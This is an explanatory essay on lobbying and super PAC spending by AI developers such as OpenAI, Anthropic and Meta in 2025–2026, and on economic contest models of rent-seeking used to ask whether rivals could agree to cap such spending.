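# Influence spending by rival AI developers and whether they could agree to limit it

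## How AI developers spend money to influence policy

AI developers and their investors spend money to influence how governments regulate the industry. They pay lobbyists, finance election campaigns, donate to advocacy groups and pay dues to trade associations, all of which can be called influence spending. In the United States, this spending grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, and some of it went to disputes in which AI companies were on opposing sides.

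The longest-running of these fights concerns preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. President Trump's 2025 spending bill for a time included a provision barring states from regulating AI for ten years, and large technology companies pushed for it (Minkin 2025, *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google supported it. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, opposed it (Washington Examiner, *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*). The Senate removed the provision. In Illinois the next spring, OpenAI and Anthropic backed competing bills (Munis 2026, *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*). OpenAI's preferred bill would free developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people. Anthropic's would require developers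 to publish safety plans and would set up a system for reporting dangerous incidents.

If two firms each spend $10 million on opposite sides of a bill, and legislators vote as they would have without either campaign, each firm has lost $10 million and gained nothing. Both would be better off if both stopped, but a firm that stops alone lets its rival campaign unopposed. A spending pact, an agreement among rivals to limit their influence spending, could solve this. Whether AI developers could make one depends on how far their spending cancels out, whether firms would keep the promise, whether antitrust law would allow it, and how similar agreements fared in other fields, all of which are disputed. It also depends on whether firms can see what their rivals spend, because they cannot otherwise hold them to a limit, and how much outsiders can see varies widely between channels.

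### Registered lobbying

Registered lobbying is paid contact with US federal officials that firms must report under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. Each quarter, a company with its own lobbyists reports its total lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000, its lobbyists' names, the subjects and bills they worked on, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. It doesn't have to break down the total by subject, name the officials its lobbyists met, or state what it asked them for. The total excludes advertising aimed at the public.

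Lobbying filings list the issues a firm worked on but not the positions it took. In the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), Anthropic reported work on export controls and on the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make American chipmakers serve American buyers before foreign ones. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, reported work on export-control reform. The filings alone don't show whether the two firms wanted the same thing or opposite things. Outsiders could therefore use filings to check a promise to cap total lobbying spending, but not a promise to stop lobbying against each other.

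The spending totals are the best-documented part of the subject. The table gives them in millions of dollars for six firms. Most of the figures come from Issue One, a bipartisan political reform group that adds up the filings every quarter, and most of the others come from the news site Axios.

| Quarter | Meta | Alphabet (Google) | Microsoft | Nvidia | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
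| Q1 2025 | 8.0 | 3.8 | – | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Q2 2025 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 (Q1 and Q2) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Q3 2025 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Q4 2025 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Q1 2026 | 7.1 | 4.1 | – | – | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Q3 2026 | 5.9 | – | – | – | – | – |

A dash means that a separate figure is missing. Several of the 2025 figures come from subtracting one of Issue One's running totals from another, so they may be off by about $0.1 million. The first-quarter total is from Minkin's *Big Tech Lobbies for a Seat at the Table* (2025); the nine-month total is from Minkin's *As Big Tech Gears Up for the 2026 Midterms* (2025); and the full-year total is from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Meta's latest figure is from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

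Meta spends the most on lobbying, and its spending has hardly changed. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent about $900,000 less than in the same quarter a year before. The growth is at younger AI companies. Over the same period, Anthropic's quarterly spending more than quadrupled and OpenAI's almost doubled. As recently as 2022, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia had no federal lobbyists, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

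Some of this growth has causes other than rivalry between developers. Anthropic spent the first quarter of 2026 in a dispute with the Pentagon over which military uses of its models it would allow, and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) found defense procurement and "acceptable use policy" among the topics in its filing. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on the company, which took its models offline for a time. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million that quarter, more than in any quarter before. Meta's filings list children's online safety, privacy and encryption alongside AI. Money that a firm spends on its own dispute with a government department does not offset rivals' spending, and no rival could offer to match a cut in it.

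The counts also disagree, which would make a cap harder to police. For the second quarter of 2026, Issue One has Alphabet at $5.3 million and Axios has Google at $3.57 million, probably because Alphabet files through several subsidiaries and Issue One adds them together. The counts for the third quarter differ by a similar amount. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in total, 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. That implies roughly $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the three firms add up to $4.4 million. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, gives a third-quarter total of nearly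 $6 million, with record spending by each firm. POGO may be adding the separate reports that outside lobbying firms file about their clients, which would count some money twice, but that is a guess. Both sources show that spending rose.

Rivals also hire some of the same lobbyists. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counts 307 lobbyists paid for by the six firms in the table in the first quarter of 2026, and 324 in the second. Thirty-one of the 324 worked at outside lobbying firms with two or more of the six as clients.

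### Trade associations, the states and Brussels

A trade association lobbies for a group of companies and pays for it out of their dues. Its quarterly report gives its total spending and the subjects it lobbied on, but not how much each member contributed or which members pushed for what. TechNet, an association of technology companies, spent $440,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and NetChoice, which represents internet businesses, spent $60,000. The Data Center Coalition's spending rose from $123,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $420,000 a year later, its largest quarter up to then. These sums are small compared with what the companies spend directly, but the associations are relevant because competitors already pool money in them for causes they agree on.

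State lobbying is harder to track because each state has its own definition of lobbying and its own register, and no public body combines the totals. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) used filings with New York's ethics commission to show that several large technology companies had raised their spending on AI policy since 2023. Anthropic first registered in New York in July 2025. Much of the contest over AI policy takes place in state capitals because Congress has so far failed to override state AI laws.

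Broader estimates are hard to interpret. The *Lobbying Tracker*, run by the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of the industry, puts spending by seven companies and their allied groups at $1.3 billion since 2020. Issue One's eight companies reported $71 million in 2025, so much of the $1.3 billion presumably comes from the allied groups' own budgets, and those groups also work for other members and on other issues. The tracker still excludes state and local lobbying, grants to think tanks and university centres, and lawsuits against existing laws.

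American firms also lobby abroad. The *Financial Times* compared the European Union's lobbying register with the meeting records of the European Parliament and Commission. It found that Google and its subsidiaries had held 302 meetings with EU policymakers since the 2024 European election, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, each more than any single European company (Andersen, 2026, *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU*). The same analysis found that the American companies also spent more on lobbying there than any single European company (Kitson, 2026, *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*).

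### Super PACs and advocacy nonprofits

A US company may not give its own money to a candidate for federal office, but it may sponsor a political action committee that collects contributions from employees and gives limited amounts to candidates. These committees play a minor role. Meta's committee gave $663,200 to 148 sitting members of Congress from 2021 to 2026, split almost evenly between the parties, according to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc* page.

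The large sums go through super PACs. These may raise unlimited amounts from companies and individuals and spend as much as they like on elections, as long as they do not give to candidates or coordinate with them. They must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. Advocacy nonprofits, or 501(c)(4)s, may also spend on politics as long as it is not their main purpose, and they generally do not have to disclose their donors to the public. When a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit's name, but the public usually cannot find out who funded the nonprofit.

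### Leading the Future and Public First

Two networks dominated AI election spending in the 2026 midterms. One of them, Leading the Future, is a super PAC with affiliates that started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, argue for rapid AI development and light regulation on grounds of economic security and competition with China. They want a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that its donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna.

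By mid-April 2026, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million. In the first quarter of that year, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, the main super PAC gave $13 million to related groups, including $5 million each to American Mission PAC and Think Big PAC and $3 million to a state committee in Florida. The network has one arm for each party, and American Mission is the Republican one.

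Public First, by contrast, is centred on a nonprofit, Public First Action, which advocates for AI safety rules and transparency. Its leaders include Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. The network also has three super PACs: Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and the bipartisan Public First PAC, which gave the other two about $1 million in total in early 2026. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and was its only publicly known donor that spring. Carson said in April that the group had more than $50 million on hand. If so, at least $30 million had come from undisclosed donors.

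Anthropic seems to have given Public First Action a second $20 million in late July, for a total of $40 million. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reported the gift in the *New York Post* in September. The evidence is thinner than for the first gift because it rests on this one article, which wrongly describes the nonprofit as a super PAC, though the amount is plausible. Either gift alone is more than five times what Anthropic spent on registered lobbying in the first half of 2026, so a pact that covered only registered lobbying would miss most of the company's influence spending.

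Super PACs from the two camps spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited by Stan. Their largest clash was a Democratic primary in New York in June, where Leading the Future spent more than $8 million and the other side spent $10 million to $15 million, depending on the account. By early November Leading the Future had just over $20 million left. Even if it had spent the entire $79 million itself, its spending and remaining cash would fall about $40 million short of the sum it announced in April. State races, general advertising about AI and running costs could account for some of the gap, and some of the announced money may have been pledges that donors had yet to pay. Whatever the explanation, a tally of spending on congressional seats understates what the networks have cost their donors.

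Meta also has its own committees for state politics, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project, and in 2025 it pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to them. Innovation Council Action, an advocacy nonprofit supported by the White House adviser David Sacks, planned to grade members of Congress on their loyalty to the president's AI agenda and use the grades to decide whom to support and oppose.

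### Company money and personal money

Any pact would have to deal with the difference between company money and personal money, which press accounts often blur by describing the election fight as OpenAI against Anthropic. Anthropic's and Meta's gifts are company money. The money connected to OpenAI is the Brockmans' own, and the company itself is not among the large donors that Stan names. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Andreessen Horowitz is harder to classify because Leading the Future received both partnership money and private fortunes from it, raising $25 million in the first quarter of 2026 entirely from the firm and its two founders. The firm is an investor and does not develop AI models, but it also has a registered lobbying operation, which cost $1.3 million in the third quarter of 2025.

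The other side also receives personal gifts, on a much smaller scale. A few Anthropic employees gave between $1,000 and $100,000 each to Defending Our Values PAC, as did some employees of the software company Adobe.

An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic as companies would restrict spending from Anthropic's treasury but leave Brockman free to donate his own money. It would not apply to Andreessen or Horowitz. Published totals tend to obscure this difference between corporate and individual donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), from a group that wants stricter campaign finance law, reports over $180 million in gifts to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms, a total that combines both kinds of donor.

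### The sums in proportion

This spending is cheap for the donors. The same Campaign Legal Center study puts the revenue of the American AI market at about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, at more than $100 billion in 2026. The $180 million in political gifts is less than half of 1 percent of the lower figure. The share is far smaller for the largest firms. Meta spent $26.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, a record for the company, but that was less than 0.02 percent of its 2024 revenue of about $164 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic are each valued at close to $1 trillion. Firms this large are unlikely to agree to spend less just to save money.

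Other industries have spent more than AI developers. Campaign Legal Center describes the AI networks as a close copy of the cryptocurrency industry's. Crypto's main super PAC network, Fairshake, spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections, while the AI camps spent $79 million two years later. The gap is larger in federal lobbying, where drug and health-product companies spend more than $380 million a year, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in American politics. The six firms in the table spent about $64 million combined on lobbying in 2025, on all subjects.

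The gap is somewhat smaller by a broader measure. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbying firms took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025 from clients of all kinds. Of that, $37.2 million came in the fourth quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier. Totals like these probably include a fair amount of work on other subjects, because lobbying reports do not divide fees by subject.

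## The case that the spending is wasteful and that rivals would gain by limiting it

The argument that rival AI developers waste money on influence comes from the economics of rent-seeking. A rent is a gain that comes from a favourable government rule rather than from making something of value, and rent-seeking is spending resources to compete for one. When OpenAI and Anthropic back competing bills on AI liability, the money improves neither company's models, and the losing side gets nothing for it.

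### Rent-seeking

Gordon Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, first published in 1967, started the study of rent seeking. Economists had been finding that monopolies and tariffs did very little harm. Most of the estimates in a table that Tullock later reprinted were below 0.2 percent of national income. Economists counted only the loss from sales that high prices prevented. They treated the extra money that the remaining customers paid as a transfer to sellers, which leaves society as a whole no poorer. Tullock objected that people spend time and money trying to get such transfers, and others spend time and money trying to stop them. A burglary only moves a radio from one house to another, but the burglar's working hours and the neighbours' new locks are a real cost. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, writes that transfers "are converted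 into social costs" when people use up resources to capture them.

Krueger, in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), named this activity rent-seeking and described how it works in countries that limit imports by licence. Where governments handed out licences in proportion to factory size, firms had a reason to build factories they did not need. Where governments divided licences among all the wholesalers who applied, too many small wholesalers stayed in business. Where officials decided case by case, business owners travelled to the capital, hired officials' relatives or paid bribes. Krueger estimated that the rents available in India in 1964 equalled 7.3 percent of national income, and that rents from import licences alone in Turkey in 1968 equalled about 15 percent of national product.

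In Krueger's model, workers leave farming to chase licences until the average reward is no better than a farm wage. The labour that farming loses is then worth as much as the rents, so competition uses up all of them. Krueger did not estimate what share of the Indian and Turkish rents people actually used up, as David Henderson notes in an encyclopedia entry on rent-seeking. The result also depends on anyone being free to join in. In AI policy a few companies and investors supply most of the money, so the useful models are those with few rivals.

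### The lottery contest

Tullock published such a model in 1980. In this literature, a contest is a game in which rivals spend money to win a prize and nobody gets the money back. In the simplest version, as in a lottery, a player's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a firm that accounts for 60 percent of the spending has a 60 percent chance of winning.

Suppose that n firms compete for a prize worth V to each of them. A firm that spends x, while its rivals together spend S, can expect to gain

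V·x/(x + S) − x.

One more dollar raises the expected prize by V·S/(x + S)². The firm keeps adding money until that figure falls to one dollar. Since the firms are identical, they all end up spending the same amount, so S equals (n − 1)x. Substituting this in gives the spending of each firm:

x = (n − 1)V/n²

Together, n firms competing for a prize worth V spend (n − 1)V/n. Economists call the share of the prize spent this way *rent dissipation*, and it rises with the number of contestants. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, calculate that two contestants use up half the prize and ten use up 90 percent.

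Suppose two AI developers are on opposite sides of a bill, and each would gain $100 million from getting its way. If each spends $25 million and wins half the time, each nets $25 million on average. If neither spent anything, and legislators were equally likely to side with either, each would net $50 million on average. The $50 million they spend between them doesn't change either firm's chance of winning.

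Neither firm gains by changing its spending alone. If one drops to $15 million while the other stays at $25 million, it saves $10 million, but its chance of winning falls from 50 to 37.5 percent, which lowers its expected winnings by $12.5 million. If it instead spends an extra $10 million, its chance rises to about 58 percent, which raises its expected winnings by $8.3 million.

The same incentives would undermine a spending pact. Suppose the two firms promise to spend no more than $5 million each. The table shows one firm's average net gain, in millions of dollars, depending on what both firms do.

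| | Rival spends 5 | Rival spends 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm spends 5 | 45 | 11.7 |
| Firm spends 25 | 58.3 | 25 |

Each firm gains by spending $25 million whatever its rival does. Both therefore break the promise and end up with $25 million each instead of $45 million. A promise to spend nothing is even weaker, because a single dollar wins the prize against a rival that spends nothing. Firms that compete repeatedly can punish a breach, which changes the incentive to break a promise.

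Tullock's general version lets money matter more or less than it does in a lottery. It raises each player's spending to a power r before comparing them, and each firm then spends r(n − 1)V/n². The lottery is the case where r equals 1. If r is 0.2, a firm that spends twice as much as its rival wins only about 53 percent of the time, and each of the two developers spends $5 million. If r is 1.5, the same firm wins about 74 percent of the time, and each spends $37.5 million. In this model, if lobbying barely affects policy, firms spend little on it and a pact would save them little.

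In 1985 the economist Gary Becker wrote, in a passage that Hillman and Ursprung quote, that efficiency would rise if all groups could agree to spend less on political influence. He thought limits on campaign contributions might be evidence of such cooperation, but added that little was known about how well it worked. Becker wrote this despite taking a fairly favourable view of lobbying in general. In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), he had modelled politics as a contest between pressure groups and concluded that the competition tends to weed out the most costly policies.

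### Unequal stakes

Real rivals seldom have the same amount at stake. In a lottery contest between two sides with prizes worth v1 and v2, total spending is v1·v2/(v1 + v2), according to Hillman and Ursprung, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined stakes. Spending is lower than in an even contest because the side with less to gain holds back, and the other side needs to spend less to beat it.

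Suppose the bill is worth $100 million to one developer and $40 million to the other. The first spends $20.4 million and the second $8.2 million, so the first wins about 71 percent of the time. On average, the first nets $51 million and the second $3.3 million.

If both firms stopped spending and each had an even chance of winning, the second would net $20 million, much more than it does when both spend. The first would net $50 million, slightly less than when both spend, because the $20.4 million it saves doesn't make up for its chance of winning falling from 71 to 50 percent. The firm with more at stake loses from this kind of mutual restraint whenever its rival's stake is less than about 41 percent of its own.

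A pact to cut spending by equal percentages would avoid this problem. If both firms halved their spending, the odds would stay at 71 to 29, and both would gain. Rivals with unequal stakes therefore have a reason to prefer percentage cuts to a single cap for all. A cap of $2 million each on registered lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, for example, would have cut Meta's spending by two-thirds and left Anthropic's unchanged. But percentage cuts need an agreed starting point, and each firm would want its own to be high.

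### Contests that the higher spender always wins

In a lottery, a firm that spends less than its rival can still win, but in an all-pay auction the highest bidder always wins and the others still pay what they bid. Arye Hillman and John Riley analysed all-pay auctions in 1989, as did Michael Baye, Dan Kovenock and Casper de Vries in the 1990s.

Neither firm can safely settle on a fixed amount in this game. If one firm knows its rival will spend $20 million, it can win by spending slightly more, and the rival then has the same reason to raise its own bid. Once the bids reach what the prize is worth to the weaker firm, that firm does better to drop out. The stronger firm then has no reason to spend much, so the weaker one can come back in. The only stable outcome is for both firms to choose their spending at random, so that neither can predict the other's.

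When both value the prize at $100 million, each picks an amount between zero and $100 million, with every amount equally likely. Together they spend an average of $100 million, the full value of the prize, so neither makes a profit on average. A pact that turned the contest into a coin toss would be worth $50 million to each, twice as much as in the lottery contest.

With stakes of $100 million for the stronger firm and $40 million for the weaker one, total spending is much lower. The stronger firm picks an amount between zero and $40 million, because its rival will never spend more. The weaker firm stays out 60 percent of the time and otherwise picks an amount in the same range. On average the stronger firm spends $20 million and the weaker one $8 million, a total of $28 million. The stronger firm wins 80 percent of the time and gains an average of $60 million after its spending, while the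 weaker firm breaks even on average.

### How a cap can raise spending

*Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) shows that a cap on spending can raise the total. Suppose a rule limits each firm to $18 million in the unequal all-pay auction above. Without the cap, the weaker firm stays out most of the time because it is likely to be outspent. With the cap, it can guarantee at least a tie by spending $18 million. A tie is worth $20 million to it, half of its $40 million prize, so it always spends the full amount. The stronger firm has to do the same or lose, so the total rises from $28 million to $36 million.

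In this example, any cap between $14 million and $20 million raises total spending. A cap below $14 million lowers it, because two sums under $14 million add up to less than $28 million. A cap between $20 million and $40 million leaves the average total unchanged.

A low enough cap can also raise total spending by drawing in more rivals. Without a cap, only the two firms with the highest stakes spend anything. If they were the only firms, a cap of $11 million each would cut the total to $22 million. But suppose a third firm has $36 million at stake. A one-in-three chance of winning is worth $12 million to it, so it spends $11 million to take part, and the three firms spend $33 million in total, more than the two would have spent without a cap.

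Che and Gale noted that spending on congressional races had doubled since Congress limited campaign contributions in the 1970s. They did not treat this as proof that the limits raised spending, since much else had changed and donors had ways around the limits.

There are three main replies. The first concerns the type of contest. In *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, Hanming Fang (2002) found that the perverse effect does not occur in a lottery contest. When a cap restrains the stronger firm, the weaker one spends a bit more, but the increase is smaller than the stronger firm's cut. The table compares the two models for firms with stakes of $100 million and $40 million.

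| Cap on each firm | All-pay: total spending | All-pay: net gain, stronger firm | All-pay: net gain, weaker firm | Lottery: total spending | Lottery: net gain, stronger firm | Lottery: net gain, weaker firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 60 | 0 | 28.6 | 51.0 | 3.3 |
| 18 | 36 | 32 | 2 | 26.8 | 49.1 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 20 |

The lottery model seems closer to the politics of AI. A super PAC can outspend its opponents and still lose the race, and a legislator with strong views may ignore the better-funded side. If so, a cap on AI developers probably wouldn't raise their total spending. In both models, however, the table shows that the stronger firm nets less under each of these caps than with no cap, so it would refuse to sign a pact, though a government could impose the cap on it. In the all-pay case, the two firms together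 would gain $10 million from spending nothing, but the weaker firm would have to pay the stronger one at least $10 million to leave it as well off as before.

A second reply is that Che and Gale assume the stakes are already known when the cap is set. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* finds that a lower cap always reduces the total spending expected before the stakes are known, although it can still raise spending for some particular stakes. This is encouraging for a pact, because firms would presumably sign it for several years, before they knew which bills would come up.

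The third reply is that firms can get around caps. Che and Gale assume that nobody can exceed the limit at any price. Kaplan and Wettstein, in a 2006 comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, assume that a firm can exceed it by paying more, either by risking a fine or by switching to a less efficient kind of spending. Their examples include the Israeli party that won the 1999 election, which was fined $3.2 million for breaking campaign finance laws, and the University of Oregon, which obeyed strict rules on recruiting athletes but spent $3 million on a football locker room.

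Under this assumption, a cap reduces what rivals spend in the capped channel but changes neither their total cost nor each one's chance of winning. This is because the firms can be treated as choosing how much cost to bear, including fines and inconvenience, instead of how much money to spend. Whoever bears more cost still wins, so the contest is the same as before. In the example, the firms would still bear $28 million in costs on average. The result holds only if both firms face the same costs and those costs rise smoothly past the cap.

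Che and Gale's (2006) reply, also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, drops the condition that costs are equal. If the stronger firm is also the better fundraiser, a limit on money restrains it more than its rival, because the rival can rely on other kinds of effort. The contest becomes closer and the total cost rises, as in their original model. A fine does not have this effect, but a nonmonetary penalty such as prison does.

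AI developers would have many ways around a cap. Pastine and Pastine, who study donations routed through political parties to avoid US contribution limits, point out that in these models a cap changes neither the policy outcome nor the lobbyists' costs as long as some less efficient channel stays open. This result assumes the politician doesn't care which side wins. Economists call it substitution when money moves to an unrestricted channel, for example from registered lobbying to super PACs. Some firms could do this more easily than others, because a cap on company money would restrain Anthropic but not the Brockmans.

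### Why the sums are so small

These models predict far more spending than anyone observes. If two rivals in a lottery contest together spend half the prize, then billion-dollar policies should attract hundreds of millions of dollars in influence spending. Tullock pointed out in 1972 that actual spending was much lower. American campaigns were then spending about $200 million in total, while hundreds of billions in public spending and regulatory costs were supposedly at stake. Economists call this Tullock's paradox.

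Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) updated the comparison in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* Candidates, parties and other organisations raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, and the federal government spent $2 trillion that year. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million in 2000, when the government bought $134 billion in goods and services from the industry. By one estimate, $192,000 in contributions saved the sugar subsidy in a 1985 House vote. The subsidy was worth more than $5 billion to the industry over five years, so the contributions came to about 0.004 percent of its value.

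If the returns were that high, more firms would try to earn them. But 40 percent of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee, and only 4 percent of committees' gifts to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit.

Part of the gap comes from how it is measured. A defence contractor has to build the aircraft, so only the profit above the normal level is a rent, and that may be a small fraction of the $134 billion. Ansolabehere and colleagues also counted campaign contributions but not lobbying, on which companies often spend much more. These corrections narrow the gap but do not close it, since even Meta's lobbying budget is a tiny share of its revenue. According to *Rent Seeking* (2017), a working paper from the research network CESifo, an exact total cannot be calculated because data are scarce and people deny that any rent-seeking took place.

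Ansolabehere and colleagues think most campaign giving is a form of consumption, like giving to public radio, rather than an investment. People give because they care about politics, enjoy taking part or have friends who asked them. About $2.4 billion of the $3 billion came from individuals, and the average gift was around $115, too little to buy anyone a subsidy. Presidential campaign spending was about the same share of national income in 2000 as in 1912, even though the government had grown enormously. A sample of 94 top executives gave about 0.05 percent of their pay, close to the share of national income that the whole country spent on campaigns. Because politicians can raise money from so many individuals, interest groups have little leverage over them and so give little.

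This explanation is less convincing for AI. Ansolabehere and colleagues wrote eight years before the first super PACs, when unlimited gifts were a small part of the total. The largest donors to the AI networks gave tens of millions of dollars each, and people are unlikely to give that much just to take part in politics. Still, some of these donors may have convictions about AI that go beyond their financial interests, and they wouldn't necessarily regard their money as wasted when the other side gives too. The contest models can include such convictions, since a prize can be anything a player would pay for, but outsiders can't observe a conviction and so can't tell how large the prize is.

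Tullock had two explanations of his own, which Hillman and Ursprung endorse. One is that voters punish politicians for obvious handouts, so governments deliver favours in roundabout ways that make them worth less to the recipients. A city that wants to reward its bus drivers can't just raise their pay, but it can run half-empty buses on routes nobody needs. The drivers get only part of what the city spends, so people compete for a smaller prize.

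The other explanation is free-riding, which keeps spending down without any pact. Members of a group leave the work to one another because all of them benefit anyway. Imagine two groups of ten firms that want opposite things from a bill, with $10 million at stake for each firm. If each group acted as one, it would have $100 million at stake, and the two groups would spend $50 million in total. If every firm decides for itself how much to give, the groups spend only $5 million in total, the same as two single firms with $10 million each at stake. Adding more firms to either group doesn't change the total in this model.

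Other economists have proposed that donors get large returns on small contributions because politicians compete for money from a few big givers. Ansolabehere and colleagues reject this, arguing that high returns would attract new donors. That objection is weaker when only a few very large companies have much at stake.

The paradox also offers a rough test of whether the contest model fits the AI industry. If two equal rivals in a lottery contest had spent the $79 million that the two AI camps' super PACs put into House and Senate races in 2026, the prize would have been worth only $158 million to each. At current valuations, a rule that changed the value of OpenAI or Anthropic by even 1 percent would be worth about $10 billion to that company. Even with lobbying and state races included, the spending is far too small for stakes of that size, unless money has little effect on AI policy or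 the donors on each side are free-riding on one another. Either explanation would make a pact less valuable than the two-firm example suggests. Spending may also still be catching up with the stakes, since both companies had small lobbying budgets until recently, and in that case a pact would save more as spending grew.

### Conditions for applying the model to AI developers

The contest model assumes that rivals want the same prize, or opposite outcomes of the same decision, so that one side's win is the other's loss. The dispute over preemption fits this assumption well because the bill either passes or fails. Competition between two developers for one government contract fits it even better.

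Much other spending doesn't fit the contest model. *Allocating Lobbying Resources between Private and Collective Rents*, an article in *Political Research Quarterly*, distinguishes between rents that go to one firm and rents that a whole group of firms shares. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned its own business, while cheaper power for data centres would help every developer. The contest model gives no reason for a pact on shared aims. Firms that want the same thing tend to spend less on it than would be best for them jointly, because each hopes that the others will pay. A cap on total spending would make that worse. A cap only on spending where firms oppose each other would require someone to identify that spending, and lobbying reports don't show it.

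The model also assumes that every major spender joins the agreement. Suppose three firms want different versions of a bill, each worth $100 million to the firm that gets its way. Without a pact, each spends $22.2 million and nets $11.1 million. If all three stopped spending, each would net $33.3 million. But if only two agree to limit their spending, their best option is to cut to $12.5 million each. The third firm then raises its spending to $25 million and wins half the time. The two that cut net $12.5 million each, a gain of $1.4 million, while the third firm's net more than doubles to $25 million. If the two cut to $5 million each, they end up worse off than with no pact. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic that left out Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the rest of Leading the Future's donors would look much like this, except where the outsiders were on one signatory's side. The other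 signatory would then be limiting its own spending while its rival's allies remained free to spend.

Finally, the spending in the model affects only who wins. Firms lose the money wherever it goes, but where it goes matters a good deal to society. In Che and Gale's basic model, all the money goes to politicians, which makes it a transfer and not a loss, and they then consider what changes if part of it is wasted. The waste from a television advertisement is the work of the people who made it and the time of those who watched it, which may be worth less than the sponsor paid. A lobbyist who explains to a congressional office how a safety test works uses resources too, but the office may learn something that leads to a better law. If much of the spending is of this kind, a pact would save the firms money but leave legislators less informed.

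## The case that the spending buys something real

In the contest models, influence spending affects only who wins. Most people who do this spending would disagree. OpenAI, for example, says its direct lobbying gives policymakers insight into AI and its effects on society. That account is flattering, but political scientists have built serious theories on a similar idea.

### Lobbying as information

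Developers know far more than most members of Congress about whether a safety test can catch a dangerous model, but they have reasons to slant what they say. In the 1990s, David Austen-Smith and John Wright modeled this problem in lobbying. In their models, lobbyists pay to find out what a bill would do, or what voters think of it, and then decide what to tell a legislator who knows they are not neutral.

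In *counteractive lobbying*, a group lobbies a legislator who already agrees with it in order to answer the other side. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a bill requiring safety tests would work, and plans to vote for it. A developer that supports the bill has no reason to lobby her, but one that opposes it commissions a study and shows her the results if they look bad for the bill. The supporter now has to check the study and reply if it is wrong, because she will take silence to mean the study is right. She would be wrong 40 percent of the time if nobody lobbied, and should be wrong less often when both firms do.

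The two firms' efforts still partly offset each other, but the spending improves the vote. A pact to stop it would also leave the senator with her first impression, which would favour whichever side had more votes before anyone lobbied.

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, doubt that lobbying usually works this way. Legislators already hear from party whips, colleagues, the White House and constituents, which is often enough to decide a yes-or-no vote. Austen-Smith and Wright's model implies that lobbyists put most of their effort into undecided legislators and leave their closest allies alone, but studies of actual lobbying find that they concentrate on allies and seldom approach the undecided.

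### Lobbying as staff work

Hall and Deardorff explain this pattern by treating lobbying as a subsidy. A legislator who wants to shape a bill has to draft amendments, negotiate and build support, and no office has enough hours to do that on every issue its member cares about. Lobbyists specialise in a few issues and can supply draft text, analysis and reports on how colleagues plan to vote. This help doesn't change the legislator's opinions, but it lets them get more done on a cause they share with the lobbyist.

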